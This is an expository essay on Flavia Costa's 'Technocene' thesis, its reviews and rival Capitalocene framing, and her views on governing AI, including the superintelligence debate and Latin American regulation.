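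Techniques that work at the smallest scale, such as genetic analysis, can serve very different political ends. The American artist Heather Dewey-Hagborg reconstructed strangers' faces from DNA they had left in public places, to show how much a state or company might do with such traces. Geneticists working at the request of the Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who search for children taken by the dictatorship, developed a test that can connect a child with its grandparents when the parents are missing. Costa cites that test as an example of technology in the service of justice.

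### What the epilogue proposes

Costa closes with four challenges. The first two are surveillance and the power of technology companies, for which she proposes digital literacy, open-source software in public offices, cooperatives, regional infrastructure and limits on the conditions that users must accept. The third is the ecological crisis. Reviewers describe the fourth differently. Pugliese 
presents it as the effect of digital life on people's sense of themselves, and Flores Campos as the "Singularity", the arrival of a machine more intelligent than humanity. Costa's proposals on companies are the most concrete. Flores Campos finds mainly a call for the humanities and social sciences to get involved on the climate and the Singularity.

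### Capitalism or technology?

The most serious rival to Costa's account is the view that capitalism is the cause, which Vallejos (2025) sets out in *Del antropoceno al tecnoceno*. The American historian Jason Moore objects to the term "Anthropocene" because it implies that every human way of life is to blame for what one economic system did. He places the break between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, when people began to treat nature as something outside society and available for use. The Argentine sociologist Maristella Svampa likewise connects the danger to the expansion of capital and the dominant models of development. Both prefer the name Capitalocene.

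Costa agrees that humanity as a whole is not responsible, but she does not see "Capitalocene" and "Technocene" as competing terms. In her view, each narrows the vague "Anthropocene" to something people can act on, and researchers on capitalism are working in parallel with her. She told Santorcuato that the focus should be on the problem rather than on who is right.

That is a sensible way to divide up research, but it leaves the question of cause open. Moore's and Costa's starting dates are at least a century and a half apart, so the two names cannot refer to the same period. Chernobyl supports Costa, since a socialist state built and ran the reactor. The platforms support Moore and Svampa, because it is hard to explain without mentioning profit why companies collect so much data. Costa uses this kind of explanation herself, and capitalism matters more to her argument than her title suggests.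 Penchansky reports that she attributes the concentration of wealth and the destruction of ecosystems to political and economic decisions, and that she names the world's richest people.

### The geologists' refusal

A different objection came from the geologists who had to approve the Anthropocene as a formal unit of geological time. They voted against it in early 2024, and the International Union of Geological Sciences declined to recognise it. Jan Zalasiewicz, a leading supporter of the proposal, and his colleague Martin Head asked for the vote to be annulled because they considered it premature.

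Costa told Santorcuato that social research does not depend on the ruling. The evidence that people have pushed natural systems past points of no return, or close to them, still exists, whatever geologists call the period. She also thinks a new term needs a long trial before it becomes a technical concept, and she expects the dispute to continue.

She is right about the evidence, since a vote on how to divide geological time does not change physical evidence such as the plutonium in a lake bed. But the failure of the Working Group's proposal weakens the first advantage she claims for "Technocene" in the 2025 essay, which is that the term agrees with the group's chronology.

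### The reviews

Reviews of the book were favourable, but some of the warmest came from Costa's colleagues. Rodríguez, who reviewed it in the journal *Hipertextos*, teaches in the same seminar and edited *La salud inalcanzable* with her. He praises her for using theory to organise a mass of facts without resorting to jargon, and for avoiding the catastrophism of Günther Anders and Paul Virilio, two thinkers who influenced her. Ferrer (2023) heads the chair where she teaches and founded *Artefacto* with her. His review in *Revista Anfibia*, which also appeared in Portuguese, calls the book a triumph. Vilardo's favourable review appeared in *Avatares*, the journal of UBA's communication degree.

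Reviewers further away also praised the book. Lerman, in a cultural industries journal of the Universidad Nacional de José C. Paz, calls it essential for understanding the period. Pugliese, in *Reseñas/CeLeHis*, values how Costa gets readers to imagine accidents that have not happened yet. Penchansky, in the Colombian political science journal *Forum*, likes that Costa offers ways to respond as well as a diagnosis. The Brazilian literary scholar Amâncio admires the book's breadth in *O conceito de Tecnoceno de Flávia Costa* (2023), a review for the journal *MATLIT*.

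Flores Campos makes the clearest criticisms, in the Chilean philosophy journal *Resonancias*. He recommends the book and likes its position between specialist and popular writing, but he thinks Costa sometimes loses the larger argument in the detail. He finds some passages journalistic, with too many names and long lists. He wanted her to do more to build a general philosophy of technology, to include Hans Jonas, who wrote on responsibility towards future generations, and to properly discuss Anders, who appears only in the epigraphs. Costa told La Voz that she was writing for interested non-specialists, which may excuse the style but not the absence of Jonas, because exposure of future generations is part of her definition.

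Several of these reviewers make the normal accident central to their account of the book, but none checks whether the pandemic meets Perrow's criteria for one. The favourable reception is therefore better evidence that readers in 2020 and 2021 found the idea useful than that it is correct.

Despite his praise, Ferrer disagrees with Costa about art. She hopes that artists can help people imagine a fairer world. He answers that neither art nor philosophy has any duty to improve the world, and that justice takes ethical and political courage. Her own examples partly support him, since Dewey-Hagborg's faces can make gallery visitors uneasy about DNA, but the Grandmothers' test came out of a political campaign.

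## What does she say about artificial intelligence and how to govern it?

Costa thinks artificial intelligence is a high-risk technology that is already changing who holds power, and she wants Latin American countries to govern it together. Her most detailed proposals, from 2024, are for a common legal framework, safety policies and research into accidents. Her remarks to the press in late 2026 are mostly warnings.

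### The letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The letter appeared while Costa and Mónaco were preparing their account of the team's research at IDAES. They noted its famous signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Harari, and announced that AI would be central to their work in the coming years.

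The two of them were thinking of artificial general intelligence, which they defined as a system's ability to do any intellectual task a human can. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since a machine could reach it without outdoing the best people at anything. They thought artificial general intelligence could soon profoundly affect politics, culture and the economy.

They planned research in four parts: theory, areas of impact, a map of the actors, and laws. The maps that students make at TecnocenoLab continue the work on actors and laws.

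Costa also wrote "Niñxs jugando con una bomba" ("Children Playing with a Bomb"), an essay for Revista Anfibia. The title recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of people facing the prospect of superintelligence to small children playing with a bomb. One bibliography dates the essay to 2022, but it must be from 2023 if Costa wrote it in response to the letter.

### Machines that know what people cannot trace

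In her 2024 conversation with Santorcuato, Costa listed AI alongside nuclear energy, which is her main example of "inhuman powers" and needs strict safety protocols to stay under control.

The comparison is a good argument for monitoring AI permanently. A reactor that passed inspection last year can still fail today, and a well-tested AI model can fail when a company connects it to a system nobody tested it with. But AI is harder to monitor than reactors, which are few, stay in one place and have operators who know which temperatures are dangerous. Anyone can copy a published model, and no single measurement shows that it has become unsafe.

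Costa also described a danger she calls the "accident of time", adapting a phrase from Paul Virilio. She took the idea from Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, in which the robotics developer Sebastian Thrun says that when one machine learns something, they all learn it. People, by contrast, have to write books and read them, and each generation starts again by learning to walk and read. Costa imagines a future in which machines have accumulated so much information that nobody knows where it came from. Experts can now open a "black box" and explain what is inside, but she wonders whether that expertise will also pass to machines.

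She sees the beginnings of this in nuclear power, aviation and finance, though she does not think relying on machines is always a loss. Astronomers could never process everything the Hubble telescope records, but they are good at their work because they understand how to use the instrument. Costa wants social scientists to learn to use AI in the same way.

Suppose a bank's lending program rejects an applicant, and the people who built the program have left. The staff can read the decision but cannot explain it or tell whether it is a mistake. Astronomers avoid this problem as long as some of them can check the telescope.

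Thrun's remark is too simple, however. A program's new skill reaches other machines only if someone copies it to them, and companies rarely share their best models with competitors. Costa likewise told Santorcuato that generative systems continue to learn from one another after their initial training, but the chatbots of 2024 generally did not. Their developers retrained them and decided when to release the new version. This matters for her purposes because a regulator can act on a company's decision.

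### Replacing democracy

Costa told Santorcuato that certain powers want to replace democracy with an automated system. She thinks talk of a "crisis of democracy" partly misses this. In her view, AI can take over decisions that people used to reach by discussion, in parliaments and newspaper offices alike. A year earlier, she and Mónaco had listed the future of the political system among the major decisions that people hand over to technical and social devices.

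Costa's argument depends on her belief that people will always disagree about values and compete for power and resources, even in a society without classes. No calculation can therefore find an answer that suits everyone. For example, parents who oppose a town council's plan to close a school can try to persuade the council at its meeting. If a program ranks the schools and the lowest one closes automatically, the parents still disagree but have nobody to persuade.

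She did not tell Santorcuato which powers she meant, so this part of her claim is hard to check. Replacement can also happen without a plan. An office with too few staff may buy a program to sort benefit claims, and a few years later nobody there remembers how to assess one by hand. Her distinction is still useful because people who see a crisis will try to restore trust in parties and elections, while people who see a replacement will ask which decisions must stay with human beings.

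Costa also worries about the size of the companies involved. The largest operate at every level of the internet, from submarine cables and devices to software, content and the systems that organise it. They deal with each user separately, so someone in a dispute with Google is expected to sue it alone, which Costa considers hopelessly unequal. She says that liberalism freed Europeans of the Enlightenment from the weight of church and rank, but that leaving individuals alone with the platforms abandons them.

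### What she wants governments to do

Santorcuato asked Costa what Latin American countries should do about all this, and her answer is the fullest set of proposals she has made in an interview:

- A common legal framework for the region, with enough force behind it to make companies comply.
- A shared position in international negotiations, especially on personal data.
- Safety policies that balance the development of AI against its risks.
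- Research into accidents, so that each country learns how the technologies it uses can fail.
- A joint strategy for natural resources, including a decision on which ones are worth extracting.

Costa thought Chile was reacting better than Argentina at the time. In 2021 Chile became the first country to pass a law on "neurorights", which protects people from technologies that could read or interfere with their thoughts. It was also working on AI legislation. Costa added that a region may find it easier than a single country to enforce such laws.

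Costa would accept less than a treaty as a first step. Specialists, scientists and policymakers in each country could form networks and keep in touch, and her group was already building links with universities in Chile, Colombia and Mexico. This is realistic, but such networks can only advise. A common law would need governments to agree, and their interests differ. For instance, Argentina and Chile export lithium, while other countries in the region have little to gain from a joint lithium policy.

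Costa's most distinctive proposal is accident research. In aviation, investigators publish the cause of a crash, and airlines that were not involved change their procedures. A hospital in Córdoba could likewise investigate why a foreign diagnostic program missed a tumour and publish the cause. But the investigators would need the program's records, and the company might refuse to hand them over, so accident research depends on the legal powers that Costa also asks for.

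### Light software and heavy machines

The Universidad Diego Portales in Chile published Costa's essay "Tecnoceno" in 2025. Costa begins with Italo Calvino, who in 1985 praised lightness as a quality that literature should keep in the next millennium. He observed that software is light and hardware heavy, and that software needs hardware but controls it.

Costa says AI has changed the world because it is fast, fluid and precise at tasks such as recognising patterns. But it also needs servers, satellites and rare-earth mines, which a person asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't see. She writes of "sacrifice zones", whole regions that suffer lasting environmental damage and lack of investment.

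She also draws on the Argentine novelist Ricardo Piglia, who rewrote Calvino's proposals from what he called a suburb of the world. Piglia wanted writers to seek truth and clarity and to let others speak. Costa turns this into three challenges for the age of AI: defending truth when deception is easy, looking after democracy when platforms stir up emotion and divide people, and understanding systems that can calculate more than humans can.

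The essay contains more questions than rules. She describes the rush to regulate AI in 2023 as a "normative fury" and asks which blocs of power the new rules strengthen. This is a fair question because an expensive licensing system could protect the public and also keep small competitors out. She also recalls Virilio's idea that whoever invents the train invents the derailment, and asks what accidents belong to AI. One possible example is a chatbot inventing a court case that a lawyer then cites before a judge. Older software could lose a document or retrieve the wrong one, but it did not make up convincing precedents.

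In the same essay, Costa describes the present as a time "between accidents", meaning the pandemic and the mass release of new AI systems. "Accident" is an odd word for the release, since companies chose to make it, though what happened afterwards may have surprised them.

### Vidas artificiales

*Vidas artificiales*, published by Taurus in 2026, starts from the same two events. The fact box in Perfil's review gives the subtitle as "technique after the accident", but the review itself uses the usual one, which ends with "the wars of AI".

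According to the reviewer, Tejada Gómez, one of the book's central hypotheses is that the virtualisation shock of the lockdowns prepared the ground for generative AI, which produces text and images. People confined to their homes produced extraordinary amounts of data and came to depend on platforms for many activities. Costa therefore treats generative AI as a technology with an economic, political and cultural history, and rejects the idea that it appeared suddenly or is an autonomous intelligence.

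The pandemic explains the spread of generative AI better than its invention. OpenAI published GPT-3, the predecessor of the first ChatGPT, in May 2020 and had trained it mostly on text from before the pandemic, so the lockdowns could hardly have supplied its data. But when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, millions of office workers and students were already used to working and studying on screens, which made it easy for them to adopt another website.

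The "wars of AI" in the subtitle include the contest between the United States, China and the large technology companies for infrastructure, data, computing power and knowledge. Tejada Gómez stresses that algorithms depend on minerals, energy, workers and enormous concentrations of capital, so an argument about AI is also about power. The contest may also help explain why national rules are difficult, because a government that fears a rival will hesitate to slow down its own companies.

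Tejada Gómez connects the book with two writers Costa has long read, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul. AI extends Mumford's "megamachine", his name for a society organised like a machine, to mental work such as classifying and writing. Ellul, like Mumford, refused to separate technology from the society that sustains it. In Tejada Gómez's reading, Costa fears that people will organise more and more of their lives by the logic of machines, and is less concerned that machines will become human. For example, a teacher who sets only exercises that a program can mark has started to do this, even if the program is simple.

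Tejada Gómez's review is favourable and raises no objections. He praises Costa for avoiding both "technological solutionism", the belief that technology can fix any problem, and apocalyptic predictions. She focuses on what people can already observe, such as surveillance, changes in work and states that regulate too slowly. He thinks her basic political question is whether technologies will determine the future or people can still intervene together.

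### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Costa opens the chapter on superintelligence with a quotation from Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Marcus suspects that generative AI has inherited social media's unofficial motto, "move fast and break things", and warns that the damage could be far worse. In the extract that Anfibia published, Costa then quotes the Future of Life Institute's second appeal, from 22 October 2025.

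This appeal went much further than the 2023 letter. Its signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and under control, and strong public support for it.

Costa quotes the call there without backing or rejecting it. The chapter's title, "Superintelligence and the Cloud of Smoke", suggests that she suspects some of the talk about superintelligence is a distraction. The quotation from Marcus suggests that she takes the danger from the companies seriously. Tejada Gómez adds that, according to the book, nobody knows whether superintelligence will arrive or what it would do. That uncertainty could support a ban as a precaution, or count against banning something that may never exist. A ban would at least fit her earlier view that people can choose to stop doing something.

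### War, schools and power

In October 2026 Costa told Fernández Irusta that people are on a road with dangers, not in an abyss. A month later the Mendoza newspaper Los Andes attributed a stronger statement to the new book: developing AI for war is "peligrosísimo" (extremely dangerous).

Her earlier work helps explain the warning about war. Two armies with automated defences could escalate in a spiral like the Flash Crash if each system classified the other's response as an attack. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no authority can suspend a war in the same way. An international limit on automated weapons would be one response, but Costa's statement does not propose a specific rule.

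She also told Los Andes that AI changes what people know and how they know it, and that this affects learning and teaching. Her point relates to her fear about lost expertise. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may get good essays but will struggle to recognise a bad one. Her remark is compatible with schools either banning chatbots or teaching pupils to check them.

In early December she spoke in the newspaper's Pilares series about the risks of AI, the concentration of power and the difficulty of governing the technology. De la Rosa reports in *Flavia Costa en el Ciclo Pilares* that she described people today as "successful borderline" cases who have adapted to a new technical environment. The phrase seems to mean that people can cope well and still be under strain. In the 2025 essay she cited figures showing that people aged 16 to 64 in Chile, Brazil and Argentina spend eight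 and a half to nine hours a day online, and asked how the distraction affects their health and work.

### Loss of control or present harm?

Some people think Costa's emphasis on present problems is a mistake, because losing control of AI would be worse than any of them. The simplest version of this argument comes from the Argentine technologist Santiago Bilinkis, who considers it ridiculous to think that humans could set the rules for a creature more intelligent than themselves (reported in Hadad, 2026, *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*). An essay in Letras Libres (2026) describes a further step in the argument, that people should take even a low probability of losing control very seriously because the effects would be so large.

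Critics on the other side think such talk helps the companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have written a book against AI hype, published in Spanish this year as *La estafa de la IA* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). It reportedly argues that large technology companies profit from the hype at the public's expense. A company whose product might take over the world sounds like a good investment, and people discussing that possibility may pay less attention to how the company treats its workers.

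The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi also doubts that AI is intelligent, but he does not want to stop it. He told Fontevecchia (2026), in *Luciano Floridi*, that AI acts and has effects without understanding anything, and that people should adopt it intelligently and critically.

Like the critics of AI hype, Costa writes about companies, minerals, labour and surveillance, but she does not think AI is mainly a confidence trick. Her idea of the Technocene is that people have released forces they may fail to control. Bilinkis imagines losing control to a creature that escapes human rules, while Costa describes people who hand over decisions and forget how to make them. That kind of loss does not require superintelligence, so it is easier to observe and to correct early.

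Costa also doubts that warning of catastrophe is a good way to get people to act. She told Santorcuato that the end of the world has fascinated people for centuries but has never deterred them. She prefers reliable information and reasonable plans to answers that merely relieve anxiety. She finds some hope in the fact that humanity got past a nuclear crisis during the Cold War. But she admitted that authority is more dispersed today and that her confidence rests more on belief than on evidence.

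Someone who fears loss of control could reply that the Cold War is weak evidence, because several near misses ended well partly by luck. A more serious objection concerns Costa's wish for societies to learn from accidents. This works for trading programs and medical software, where people survive the failure and can investigate it, but it would not work for a superintelligence that permanently escaped control, since there might be no second chance to contain it.

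Her proposals would still be useful to both sides. Independent investigators, for example, could examine both biased hiring programs and dangerous new models. Open software is more divisive. In *Tecnoceno*, Costa recommended it for public offices, which makes sense as a way to reduce their dependence on foreign companies. But applying the same policy to the most powerful AI models would worry anyone who fears loss of control, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.
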